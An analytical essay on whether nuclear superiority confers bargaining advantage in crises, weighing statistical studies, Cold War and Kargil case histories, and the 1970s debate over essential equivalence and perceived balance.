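This explanation doesn't support the Carnegie Endowment paper's policy conclusion that superiority may be a disadvantage and that an American build-up could backfire. If vastly inferior states usually give in before a crisis, superiority wins concessions that the crisis data leave out, as in the invented table. A build-up might lead to more of these concessions, even if the United States did worse in the few crises that remained. The Fanlo and Sukin result is good evidence against expecting a large arsenal to win a crisis once it has begun, but much weaker evidence on whether a large arsenal is worth having.

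### Threats that a target can avoid and threats that surprise it

Downes and Glaser started from nuclear threats instead of crises. They counted only cases in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and backed the demand with a nuclear threat, either in words or by actions such as putting forces on alert. They found ten such threats since 1945, in nine cases. Three succeeded: the American threats to Japan in 1945 and to the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962, and the later of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

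*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026 journal version) mainly distinguishes crises in which the target had a chance to avoid the confrontation from those in which it did not. A nuclear threat usually follows a series of smaller steps, and either side can back out at each step. States with weak forces or little at stake tend to drop out early, so those that remain are fairly evenly matched; one may have the better arsenal while the other cares more. Neither the balance of forces nor the stakes at the start then predicts the winner, and the outcome depends on the signals the two sides send during the crisis. The political scientist James Fearon reached this conclusion about crises in general in the 1990s.

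In other cases the nuclear threat surprises the target, which had no reason to back out earlier because it either did not know that the other side had nuclear weapons or assumed that they were irrelevant. Japan is the clearest example, because it learned of the American bomb only when the United States used one. Downes and Glaser put Cuba partly in this group, since Khrushchev expected to install the missiles undetected. They argue that a large nuclear advantage should help in such cases, because the target has not yet taken it into account.

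If Cuba counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the other six. Downes and Glaser expect this pattern, but there are so few cases that reclassifying one would change it. One of the failures was the American warning to Egypt in 1973. Egypt had no nuclear weapons, so the theory implies the warning should have worked. Downes and Glaser can fairly reply that the threat was so vague it barely counts as one.

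Downes and Glaser doubt that states often make large concessions to avoid a nuclear threat that nobody has made yet. Such concessions would be easy to see, and they know of none. A target also has good reason to wait, because the threat may never come and it can usually still concede if it does. This is a reasonable argument that such concessions are rare. It doesn't rule out that nuclear superiority deters weaker states from challenging the stronger state's interests at all, although Suh's results count against that.

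### How much can twenty crises establish?

Sechser and Fuhrmann accused Kroenig of inflating his sample by entering every pair of states twice. They compared this to an exit poll that counts each voter twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other. Kroenig answered that scholars commonly study each participant separately, because both sides can win a crisis or both can lose. He added that his result holds when counting crises instead of participants. At least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 per cent of the twenty crises, and at least one inferior state did so in 20 per cent.

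Researchers can enter linked observations separately if they adjust for the links when estimating the result's uncertainty. Kroenig did this, but an error in his data led the software to recognise only 17 groups of linked observations instead of 26. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013) reran his analysis in a draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*. In the original version, if superiority made no difference, chance would produce a relationship this strong only about 3 times in 1,000. Correcting the error raised this to 4 in 100, and a further adjustment for the small number of groups raised it to 7 in 100. The conventional threshold for statistical significance is below 5 in 100.

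Seven in 100 is not very different from 4 in 100, so the correction weakens Kroenig's evidence without refuting it. A more serious problem is that other reasonable choices weaken it further. When Higgins and colleagues dropped Britain and France, which was Kroenig's way of dealing with allies, the link was no longer significant. They also questioned several of his cases. France had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961. Kroenig counts Israel as nuclear-armed in the Six-Day War of 1967, but the director of the CIA told American officials shortly before the war that there were no nuclear weapons in the region. It is unclear who was ahead in the 1999 and 2001 crises between India and Pakistan, because published estimates run from effectively none to 90 weapons for India and from 24 to 90 for Pakistan.

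Higgins and colleagues found that a secure second-strike capability predicted victory more consistently than nuclear superiority did. This fits nuclear revolution theory better than Kroenig's superiority-brinkmanship theory, since it suggests that a survivable arsenal matters more than a larger one. But they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, which also applies to their own finding.

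A simpler check avoids both the duplicate entries and the model. Sechser and Fuhrmann list the project's own verdict on each of the twenty crises. The superior side won ten, the inferior side won two, and eight had no winner. They liken ten wins out of twenty to a coin flip, which counts the eight crises without a winner as defeats for the superior side. If each side had an equal chance of winning the other twelve, the superior side would win ten or more about 2 per cent of the time. Without the Congo crisis, in which the superpowers did not really confront each other, and the 1999 and 2001 crises between India and Pakistan, the score falls to seven against two. The superior side would do at least that well by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

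The United States was on the winning side in seven of the superior side's ten victories. The comparison is therefore largely between the United States and its opponents, who differed from it in wealth, naval power and much else. Higgins and colleagues found that the superior and inferior states in the data were rarely alike in other respects, so any estimate of the separate effect of warheads depends heavily on which model the researcher chooses.

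Twenty crises are enough to refute the claim that the superior side always wins, since the Soviet Union prevailed in the Berlin Wall and Angola crises with the smaller arsenal. They might also reveal a very large effect, such as the one Kroenig reports, if the coding were beyond dispute, but they are too few to distinguish a moderate effect from none. If superior states won 45 per cent of their crises and inferior states 30 per cent, a researcher would need about 160 independent cases of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

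This limit applies equally to studies that find no effect. Nuclear crises are so rare that Suh could easily have missed a modest tendency for weaker states to hold back. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 threats, but only 50 came from nuclear-armed states, and in 44 of those 50 the state gave no sign of a nuclear threat.

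## What do the case histories of nuclear threats show?

Counting non-nuclear threats provides only limited evidence about nuclear bargaining. Several scholars have instead studied crises in which a state brandished its nuclear weapons, examining what leaders wrote and said.

*Force Without War* (1978), by Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan, examined nuclear threats as part of a study of how the United States used its armed forces for political ends. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, published the essay *The Unimpressive Record of Atomic Diplomacy* in 1984, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg wrote an article on the Cuban missile crisis alone in 1985. Two books followed in 1987, *Nuclear Fallacy* by Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* by Richard Betts. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Think Again* (2017) and a companion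 chapter on failures covered threats by any nuclear-armed state.

| Survey | What it covers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Blechman and Kaplan | 215 American uses of force for political effect, 1946–75, of which 19 involved nuclear forces | The United States did no better when its nuclear lead was larger |
| Bundy | The best-known claims that nuclear threats had worked | Little evidence that they had |
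| Trachtenberg | Cuba, 1962 | Superiority hardly affected American decisions but probably made the Soviets more cautious |
| Halperin | Crises in which nuclear threats played some part | The threats were never central to the outcome |
| Betts | Eleven case studies, mostly of American threats | Neither the stakes nor the nuclear balance explains the record well |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 19 crises, 1946–2016 | Nine failures and ten claimed successes, none of them clear-cut |

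Most of these conclusions weigh against the claim that superiority gives bargaining power, but the six findings are not independent because the surveys share many of their cases. The surveys also disagree about what counts as a nuclear threat. Blechman and Kaplan included any American move that involved nuclear forces, so their list contains the 1947 flight of bombers to Montevideo for the inauguration of Uruguay's president. *Roadmap for Part III* (2017), the introduction to Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases, includes a crisis only if one side makes a nuclear threat, either in words or by alerting its forces, deploying nuclear weapons, or testing a warhead or a ballistic missile.

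The failed nuclear threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann list include the Soviet ultimatums over Berlin, American pressure on North Korea to release the captured spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Kim Jong Un's threats of 2013. They then examined the seven most serious of the ten claimed successes and found in each at least one reason to doubt that a nuclear threat had produced the concession.

Perkovich (2017) points out in his review *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that all the claimed successes date from early in the Cold War. This could lend some support to Kroenig's view, because the American lead was largest then. But several of those threats were aimed at China, which had no nuclear weapons until 1964, so nuclear revolution theory does not cover them.

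Even the early cases are doubtful. Eisenhower's administration believed that its nuclear hints had ended the Korean War in 1953. According to a 1988 Los Angeles Times review, Bundy's later book *Danger and Survival* argues that the Chinese had decided on a truce before the threat that supposedly persuaded them.

### Why did neither explanation satisfy Betts?

Betts sorted his cases into lower-risk and higher-risk groups. The lower-risk group contains the Berlin blockade of 1948, the Korean War, the Asian crises of 1954–55, Suez in 1956, Lebanon and the Taiwan Strait in 1958, and the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969. The higher-risk group contains the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, Cuba, the Middle East war of 1973, and the Carter Doctrine of 1980, Jimmy Carter's warning to the Soviet Union to stay out of the Persian Gulf. The American threats were usually vague and meant to deter. The Soviet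 Union made the threats over Suez and against China.

He considered two explanations for the record. One is the balance of interests, meaning that the side with more at stake gets its way, as nuclear revolution theorists would expect. The other is the balance of power, which is close to the argument Kroenig made a quarter century later.

The balance of interests explains some cases poorly unless we infer each side's stakes from the outcome. In 1954–55 the United States threatened China over small islands within a few miles of the Chinese coast. Washington is unlikely to have cared more about those islands than Beijing did, yet China eased off.

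The balance of power seems at first to explain the cases better, because the United States was far ahead in the 1950s and its rivals usually stopped short. But in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance*, Betts argues against the idea that those years were a golden age in which the United States was hardly vulnerable. Eisenhower didn't feel safe. In January 1956 he wrote in his diary about a briefing on a hypothetical war in which the American economy would collapse almost completely and about two-thirds of the population would need medical care, mostly with no chance of getting it.

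The same diary entry also supports Kroenig in one respect. Eisenhower noted that the Soviet Union would suffer roughly three times as much damage as the United States. If leaders reason as the formula for resolve assumes, a three-to-one difference in losses should let the United States run about three times as much risk over equal stakes. So Eisenhower knew the comparison that superiority-brinkmanship theory requires. But the entry doesn't show that he was willing to push harder because of it, and he described the American losses as a disaster.

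The record after the Soviet Union reached parity is also inconclusive. The United States still went on alert in 1973 and issued the Carter Doctrine in 1980, which suggests that it didn't need superiority to make threats. But threats did become less common, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* describes them as generally irrelevant in the later Cold War and afterwards. The loss of superiority could explain that decline, but so could a growing taboo against using nuclear weapons.

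Betts also found that American presidents were not consciously bluffing when they made nuclear threats, but were not prepared for the consequences if the threats failed. This is a problem for both theories because they assume that a leader has a settled level of resolve, and a president who makes a threat before deciding what he would do if it failed does not yet have one. Harry Truman may be an example. During the Korean War he sent nuclear weapon components to Guam as a signal to China and the Soviet Union, although he regarded using the weapons as close to taboo.

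### The American alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October Israel had turned the war around and, despite a ceasefire, surrounded Egypt's Third Army. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to send troops to enforce the ceasefire. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Nixon that if the United States would not act jointly, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone.

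That night, while Nixon was in bed, Kissinger and a few other officials put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, an alert level above the peacetime norm. The next day Egypt asked instead for a United Nations force that excluded the superpowers, and the Soviet Union agreed. Kissinger then pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army.

Kroenig counts this as an American success. According to Preble and Ruiz, he says the United States had nearly twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union and more accurate and reliable missiles and bombers. On his theory, the Soviet Union gave way first because it expected to suffer more in a war. A nuclear revolution theorist would predict the same winner, but because of the stakes. Washington was defending the status quo by trying to keep Soviet troops out of the war, while Moscow wanted to rescue a client's army, which it could also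 do by diplomacy.

Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, published an account of them in 1995. He reports that Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, said it would not be reasonable to go to war with the United States over Egypt and Syria. According to Israelyan, Brezhnev suggested not responding to the American nuclear alert, and the others agreed. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein concluded in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that the alert deterred nothing, because Moscow had not meant to send troops.

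Kosygin's remark fits nuclear revolution theory well, since he spoke about the stakes and not about warheads. A superiority theorist can fairly answer that a leader who expects to lose more in a war will find fewer things worth fighting for, and may not explain why. But Kroenig's account of 1973 then relies on a reason that no Soviet leader is known to have given.

Preble and Ruiz object to using the case at all, arguing that the war was mainly between Israel and its neighbours and that the superpowers were managing it by conventional diplomacy. Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons and attacked anyway. Years after the war, Sadat reportedly told an Israeli minister that Egypt had not advanced to the Sinai passes because Israel had nuclear weapons. If this single comment was sincere, it suggests that Israel's arsenal limited the attack without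 preventing it.

They are less convincing about the Soviet side. They trace the alert to a CIA report, later judged wrong, that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear weapons to Egypt, while most accounts give more weight to Brezhnev's letter. They also argue that Moscow would not have risked nuclear war for Egypt, because the Brezhnev Doctrine justified intervention only in socialist countries. But in 1970 the Soviet Union had sent thousands of troops to run Egypt's air defences, so it did not treat the doctrine as a limit.

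Preble and Ruiz conclude that nothing suggests American superiority won concessions from Moscow. Kroenig could reasonably object that this misses his main claim, that the United States *deterred* the Soviets from intervening. Preble and Ruiz set out to test whether superiority helps a state compel its rivals, and on that narrower question they are right about 1973. Superiority could have helped deter the Soviets only if they would otherwise have intervened, and Israelyan's account suggests that they wouldn't have.

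### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied mountain posts on the Indian side. India discovered them in May and spent about two months driving them out with infantry, artillery and air strikes. On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, said that his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. India kept attacking but did not cross the line. On 4 July Nawaz Sharif, the Pakistani prime minister, met Bill Clinton in Washington and agreed to pull the troops out.

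Outside estimates don't settle who had the better arsenal, and Preble and Ruiz say that neither government reliably knew. The evidence about readiness is also inconclusive. Bruce Riedel, an American official who attended Clinton's meeting with Sharif, wrote in 2002 that Clinton had asked Sharif whether he knew his military was preparing nuclear-armed missiles. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, wrote in his 2006 memoir that the country's nuclear capability was not yet operational. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and each man had reasons to present events as he did.

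India did have one clear advantage, its larger population. It had about a billion people and Pakistan about 140 million, so the same number of deaths would have been roughly seven times as large a share of Pakistan's population. During the next crisis, at the end of 2001, India's defence minister, George Fernandes, publicly made almost exactly Kroenig's argument. He said that India could survive a nuclear strike and hit back, while Pakistan would be finished.

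A superiority theorist would therefore say that India was willing to fight a nuclear-armed neighbour, and that Pakistan eventually backed down, because India had less to lose. Nuclear revolution theory again predicts the same winner, but its explanation is that India was recovering territory it had held, and that Pakistan's nuclear threat failed because nobody believed it would risk destruction over a few mountain posts.

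Two other features of the crisis distinguish the theories slightly better. First, Pakistan started it, although Kroenig expects the side with more to lose to be slower to start crises. He can answer that Pakistan cared a great deal about Kashmir, or that its generals expected India to accept a small loss. Second, India didn't cross the line, even though more of its soldiers died because they stayed on their own side. If Indian leaders felt that their advantage let them run more risk, they didn't show it by crossing. But India did fight, so its restraint counts only mildly against Kroenig's theory.

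Preble and Ruiz think Kargil supports neither reading, because much of the Indian and Pakistani record is still classified. They attribute the outcome to the collapse of Pakistan's military position, American pressure and the hostility of almost every other government. India's army chief, V.P. Malik, called the conflict "a limited conventional war under the nuclear shadow", and Preble and Ruiz add that nuclear weapons made both sides cautious. *Threading the Needle* also treats India's threats and use of conventional force as its main means of pressure.

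The outcome may not count as successful coercion. Sechser and Fuhrmann's chapter *Standoffs* objects to data sets that treat a military victory as a successful threat. Its example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American ultimatum to Iraq failed and the United States had to fight. India took back much of the ground by force, so by the same standard only the last withdrawals could count as a concession, and that concession was made to Clinton as much as to India.

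Preble and Ruiz also accuse Kroenig of a double standard. In 1982, six former officials from the Kennedy administration wrote in *Time* that nuclear superiority had not driven their decisions over Cuba. Kroenig discounts their account on the grounds that they were Democrats arguing against Ronald Reagan's military build-up. But for Kargil, he accepts the later statements of Fernandes and Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, saying that neither had anything to gain by citing Indian superiority.

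This criticism is sound. A defence minister can calm the public at home and frighten the enemy by saying his country would survive a nuclear war. Kroenig could reply that Preble and Ruiz shouldn't rely on Malik's memoir either, but he would still lack a document from 1999 in which an Indian leader gives relative losses as a reason for acting.

### What makes a case informative?

Both sides cite the Cuban missile crisis but quote different American officials. Kroenig quotes Douglas Dillon, Kennedy's treasury secretary, who recalled years later that American nuclear preponderance "made the Russians back off". Preble and Ruiz quote Kennedy, who asked on the first day of the crisis what difference the missiles in Cuba made, since the Soviets already had enough to "blow us up now anyway". Kennedy's remark is better evidence because it is on tape and he was the one deciding, although it doesn't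 show why Khrushchev backed down.

Memoirs are suspect evidence even when the author has no obvious motive to mislead. Truman implied in his memoirs that a blunt message had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. In the popular version, he gave the Soviet foreign minister forty-eight hours before "we're going to drop it on you". Sechser and Fuhrmann report that he never made such a threat. The story still served as a precedent for Carter's threat over the Gulf, which Betts counts among his higher-risk cases. *Time* published a senator's recollection of the Truman story in January 1980, and Daniel Ellsberg (1981) observed in his introduction to *Protest and Survive* that the issue reached newsstands the day before Carter's speech.

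Memoirs can also understate nuclear threats. Perkovich notes that as the taboo against nuclear use grew stronger, former officials tended to play down or leave out the threats they had made. So a memoir that doesn't mention the nuclear balance isn't good evidence that nobody thought about it. Records from the time are better evidence, but officials write them with their colleagues and history in mind, and Perkovich warns that they can be misleading too.

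Another problem is that the American records are by far the most complete for most of these crises. They can show why Washington thought a threat would work, but not whether it did, because that depends on why the other side's leaders gave way or held firm. The order of events can sometimes fill this gap. If the target had already decided to concede before it heard the threat, as Bundy argued about Korea, then the threat did not cause the concession, whatever the officials who made it later claimed.

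Kroenig searched his crises for "superiority talk", meaning evidence that leaders discussed the nuclear balance. He says it would have been more damaging to his theory if they had never discussed it. Preble and Ruiz answer that leaders can talk about the balance without acting on it, and that silence doesn't prove the balance was unimportant. They are right, but this applies to their own quotations as well. The most useful document would show a leader taking or refusing a particular step and saying that he is doing so because one side would lose more. A general's boast after a crisis, or a president's expression of despair during it, is much weaker evidence.

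Preble and Ruiz go further and doubt that the cases can produce general lessons. They write that Cuba and Kargil each happened once and that the circumstances will never recur. This objection has some merit. Bennett contrasts nuclear use with airline safety, where investigators have enough accidents and near misses to learn from. But Preble and Ruiz also conclude that history "consistently shows" superiority to be useless, and if four crises are too peculiar to support Kroenig's rule, they can't support the opposite rule either.

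The result of a crisis can favour one theory over the other only if the theories predict different results. In 1973 the United States had the larger arsenal and was also defending the status quo. At Kargil, India was defending the status quo and was probably the side better able to survive a nuclear war. The results of these two crises therefore can't favour either theory, though better documents would tell us more about the leaders. A case is much more useful if the side with the weaker arsenal had the greater stake in the dispute, and if we can establish this from what was known before the dispute ended. Among the crises in these surveys, the Soviet-Chinese clashes of 1969 come closest, since China was far weaker and had its own survival to consider when it agreed to talks.

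## Can a perceived nuclear advantage matter when a real one would not?

The surviving records seldom show the nuclear balance deciding what a leader did in a crisis. But a third position in the debate holds that the balance could matter anyway. On this view, extra weapons may have no military use, but they carry political weight if rivals, allies or voters believe they give an advantage. Someone who accepts nuclear revolution theory could therefore still want to match the size of a rival's arsenal.

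The formula for resolve allows for this because leaders act on the losses they expect, which may differ from the losses they would suffer. In the earlier example, a disaster worth −1,000 gave a state a resolve of about 2 per cent, and one worth −100 gave it 18 per cent. Suppose the disaster would be worth −1,000 to each of two states, but somebody wrongly believes it would be worth only −100 to one of them, the "favoured" state.

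| Who holds the false belief | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Only the rival | The rival expects the favoured state to run large risks and concedes early. If the rival stands firm instead, the favoured state has no real edge. |
| Only the favoured state | It really will run risks of up to 18 per cent, so the rival should give way first, but both states may go through more danger before that happens. |
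| Both | The rival avoids a crisis or concedes quickly. |
| Only allies or voters | The rival behaves as before, though alliances, elections and budgets may change. |

A false belief in a nuclear advantage can therefore lead a state to concede. Whether this happens often depends on what leaders believed, a question American officials argued about for most of the 1970s.

### How did equality become a goal in itself?

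In May 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. The United States then had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction, according to a summary republished by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The United States had more warheads, and it had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

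An analysis from the time, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), a think tank that favours a strong American arsenal, describes the dispute that followed. Defenders compared the limits with the forces the Soviet Union would probably have built in five years without them. Critics pointed to the terms, which allowed the Soviet Union many more launchers and much more throw-weight (the total load, mostly warheads, that a missile can send towards its targets).

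Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, won an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement. In it, Congress asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not include an explanation of what the Soviets could do with higher limits.

James Schlesinger turned the idea into defence policy. He had been an economics professor and then an analyst at the RAND Corporation (Balzer 2024) before he served as secretary of defence from 1973 to 1975. In *Annual Defense Department Report FY 1975*, Schlesinger (1974) called for *essential equivalence*, the policy that American forces should be, and be seen to be, equal overall to Soviet forces. He wanted no large gap in throw-weight, accuracy or similar qualities, partly because other countries would notice one,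 but he did not ask for a copy of the Soviet arsenal.

On this reasoning, a weapon can be useful as a signal. Schlesinger also wanted more accurate missiles that could destroy Soviet silos. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* called this less a new strategy than a forceful way to tell Moscow that the United States would continue the arms race if the next talks failed. "We will match them," said William Kaufmann, one of Schlesinger's advisers.

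The Federation of American Scientists' *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (1975) attacked the policy of equivalence for having no military theory behind it and complained that the Pentagon wanted strict equality in whichever qualities the United States was behind. One reason given for the policy was that a Soviet lead might give the Russians a "sense of exhilaration" or make third countries think less of the United States. The complaint about one-sidedness was fair, since nobody proposed giving up the American lead in warheads for the sake of equivalence. But the lack of a military purpose doesn't refute the policy, because it was openly about impressions.

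In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on a common ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers. This was the equality Jackson had asked for, but he led the critics of that ceiling too. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, replied with his own warning about appearances. According to NZPA-Reuter, he said a divisive debate would persuade Moscow that détente faced insuperable difficulties in the United States.

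The text of the 1979 SALT II treaty, as reproduced by the National Academies, adopted the "principle of equality and equal security". In the broadcast *The United States and SALT* (1979), a supporter praised the treaty for placing equal ceilings on both sides for the first time, while an opponent said that it only appeared equal and failed Jackson's test. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II*, the two camps disagreed because supporters assumed that small differences between such large forces did not matter, while opponents assumed that even seemingly marginal ones did.

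Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, defined essential equivalence in his annual reports partly by its political results. It required that Soviet forces not become usable for coercion and that American forces neither be inferior nor look it. Brown (1979), in *Department of Defense Annual Report Fiscal Year 1980*, also accepted "the principle of mutual deterrence" and wrote that the United States avoided acquiring the ability to eliminate the Soviet deterrent. He was asking Congress to fund equal forces even though he thought neither side could use them to disarm the other.

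### Nitze's calculation

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, made the most careful case for fearing Soviet numbers. In *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente* (1976), he argued that the forces to compare were those left after each side had attacked the other's weapons. A simplified example shows why this comparison alarmed him. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and two warheads reliably destroy a silo. The side that fires first can destroy all 1,000 of its rival's missiles with 200 of its own and have 800 left.

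Nitze measured throw-weight instead of missile numbers and included submarines and bombers. He concluded that by the late 1970s the Soviet Union could come out of such an exchange with more throw-weight left than the United States. He thought Soviet leaders could make the same calculation in peacetime and would press harder in disputes because of it. In 1956 he had compared nuclear weapons to the queens in a chess game, which may never take a piece but still affect which pawns can safely advance.

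*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* calls this the argument from "residual potential" and notes facts that weighed against it. The United States still had more strategic warheads, and its forces were better able to survive an attack. Some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, so part of the alarm was about the future.

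The arithmetic is sound, but it gives weak support to the claim that a surplus after the exchange would make Soviet leaders confident beforehand. The remaining American forces could still have destroyed most of the Soviet economy, and a Soviet leader would have had to find the ratio of forces reassuring despite that. Nitze inferred that a leader might, but he had no evidence from inside the Politburo that any did.

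### Kissinger's question

At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, Kissinger asked, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He wanted to know what it meant "at these levels of numbers" and what anyone could do with it. Opponents of arms control quoted the question for years. *Strategic Superiority*, a reply on conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, argued that clear American superiority had protected the United States and its allies from 1945 to 1968.

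At the 1979 Senate hearings on SALT II, Kissinger took back his earlier question about strategic superiority. He said his words had reflected "fatigue and exasperation, not analysis". He still thought the arms race was futile if both sides kept the balance. But if the United States dropped out alone, he thought a younger group of Soviet leaders would probably "figure out what can be done with strategic superiority". The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) reprints the passage from a 1982 book by Keith Payne, a critic of mutual vulnerability as a policy.

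He retreated less than his critics claimed, because after five years he still had no answer to his own question and suggested only that future Soviet leaders might find one.

He made a stronger argument in a speech in Brussels that September. NATO had relied on American superiority to make up for Soviet advantages on the ground in Europe, he said, so even equality was a revolution in the alliance's doctrine. This is an argument for the value of a real advantage, close to Kroenig's point about protecting allies, and it doesn't depend on anyone misreading the numbers.

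### Could Washington have talked the belief down?

Robert Jervis thought superiority was useless against a rival able to retaliate, but he accepted that people might still believe in it. Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because if everyone expects the side with more throw-weight to prevail, the side with less may lose heart and give way. Foreign governments had learned this expectation partly from American officials, who kept telling Congress that a Soviet lead would embolden Moscow and frighten allies. Jervis objected to buying weapons to correct the impression, because each purchase also reinforced the belief that the numbers mattered. He thought it would have been cheaper for American leaders to explain why the numbers did not matter.

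A government that has fallen behind sounds as if it is making excuses when it says that being behind is harmless. Kissinger's question was the best-known attempt by a senior official to say what Jervis wanted officials to say, and he later apologised for it. His experience is a poor test of the idea, though, because the Pentagon was promoting essential equivalence in the same year.

The Scowcroft Commission, which advised Ronald Reagan on strategic forces in 1983, offered a better reply. Its report defined deterrence as "the set of beliefs in the minds of the Soviet leaders" about American capabilities and will, shaped by their own values. On this view, if Soviet leaders thought that an advantage in destroying silos and bunkers was useful, their belief mattered even if American professors disagreed. The commission feared that if only the Soviets had this ability, they might be tempted in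 a crisis to try threats or even a limited attack.

The reply is right about whose beliefs matter, but it depends heavily on knowing those beliefs. The commission inferred Soviet beliefs from what the Soviet Union had built. By the same method, a Soviet analyst could have concluded from Brown's new missiles that he expected to win a nuclear war, even though he had written that he accepted mutual deterrence. By contrast, *Historical Compendium of U.S. Nuclear Strategic Forces Policy and Doctrine*, a collection of official statements, acknowledges at the start that nobody can know the requirements of deterrence with certainty, because an enemy's perceptions keep changing.

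Some later Soviet evidence suggests that the American fear was exaggerated. During an exercise in the early 1970s, officials told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general present recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and checked with his defence minister that it was definitely an exercise. The story comes from a 1995 Pentagon-funded study, which the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* made public.

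The same study describes Soviet leaders who recognised that nuclear war would be a catastrophe but still supported preparations to fight one. Such leaders could dread launching missiles and still hope that their rivals dreaded it more. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), a thesis that compares American interpretations with this kind of testimony, had to rely on what former officials said after the Cold War, and they had the same reasons as any memoirist to make themselves look sensible.

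### How did leaders read the balance?

The political scientist David Logan used American and Soviet archives and interviews from the Cold War to study what leaders on both sides thought about the nuclear balance. His 2022 article reports that leaders often understood the balance, and responded to it, in "inconsistent, asymmetric, and subjective ways". States judged it by several measures of quantity and quality at once, and they often had wrong or incomplete information about the other side's forces.

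Episodes described earlier show how perceptions of nuclear advantage can vary. Kissinger's view of superiority changed between 1974 and 1979. American officials worried about Soviet throw-weight and put less emphasis on their own lead in warheads. They also disagreed about the past. In the *Strategic Forces* pages of his report, Schlesinger wrote that before 1960 the United States had "a virtual nuclear monopoly", but Eisenhower, who was president for most of those years, had not felt safe.

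In the mid-1970s an honest observer could have put either side ahead:

| Measure | Side ahead |
|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union |
| Strategic warheads | United States |
| Ability of forces to survive an attack | United States |

This is a serious problem for statistical studies that use warhead counts. If Kroenig counted land-based missiles instead, the 1973 alert would become a win for the inferior side, and Soviet success in Angola in 1975–76 would become a win for the superior side. These two changes cancel out in a simple tally, but there is no reason to expect such changes to cancel out across all the crises. Logan reran two prominent studies with new data and found that their results depended on how the researcher measured the balance.

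If leaders' beliefs are what matter, a warhead count is an imperfect measure of them. Random error in that measure would usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, so a superiority theorist could argue that the true effect is larger than the measured one. But errors in measuring beliefs may not be random. A government that has just won a crisis may decide that it must have been ahead, and a researcher who used its later statements would find a link between confidence and victory that the victory had created.

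Logan's findings are awkward for both theories. Kroenig's theory requires leaders to have a reasonably accurate idea of who would suffer more in a nuclear war. The confusion Logan found partly supports nuclear revolution theory, since it suggests that the balance gave leaders no clear signal, but the theory's proponents also expected leaders to disregard numerical advantages, and many didn't. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, argues that uncertainty about technology and perceptions made the meaning of the balance "more fluid" than nuclear revolution theory allows. That uncertainty supports his case for nuclear competition only if a state can predict what a confused rival will conclude from a new missile, which is rarely easy.

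### Is the United States now behind two rivals?

The argument has returned because China is building up its forces. In 2023 the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan group of twelve experts, concluded that facing Russia and China together requires an American nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both". Its members included Kroenig but also Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, so the conclusion wasn't confined to believers in superiority.

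Preble and Ruiz complain that the commission never said how large a force would be enough. They say the same of others who want expansion, including Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, and the former officials Eric Edelman, Franklin Miller and Madelyn Creedon. Preble and Ruiz think that judging the American arsenal against imprecise estimates of two foreign arsenals shows how far the idea of superiority has spread.

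This treats two separate arguments for more warheads as one. The military argument is that if China has more missile silos, an American planner who wants to be able to strike them all while still deterring Russia needs more warheads, whatever anyone believes about the totals. A critic can dispute the plan, but it does require more warheads. The other argument, which Schlesinger made, is that a country that looks outnumbered will face bolder rivals and nervous allies.

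The second argument depends heavily on how one counts. By SIPRI's count, Russia and China together have about as many deployed warheads as the United States, but about a third more in their military stockpiles. Either way, combining their warheads makes sense only if the two countries would act together, or if one would exploit a US war with the other. For the gap to give Beijing leverage, Chinese leaders would have to think of Russian warheads as partly theirs. Participants in the American debate seem to have offered little evidence that Chinese leaders do.

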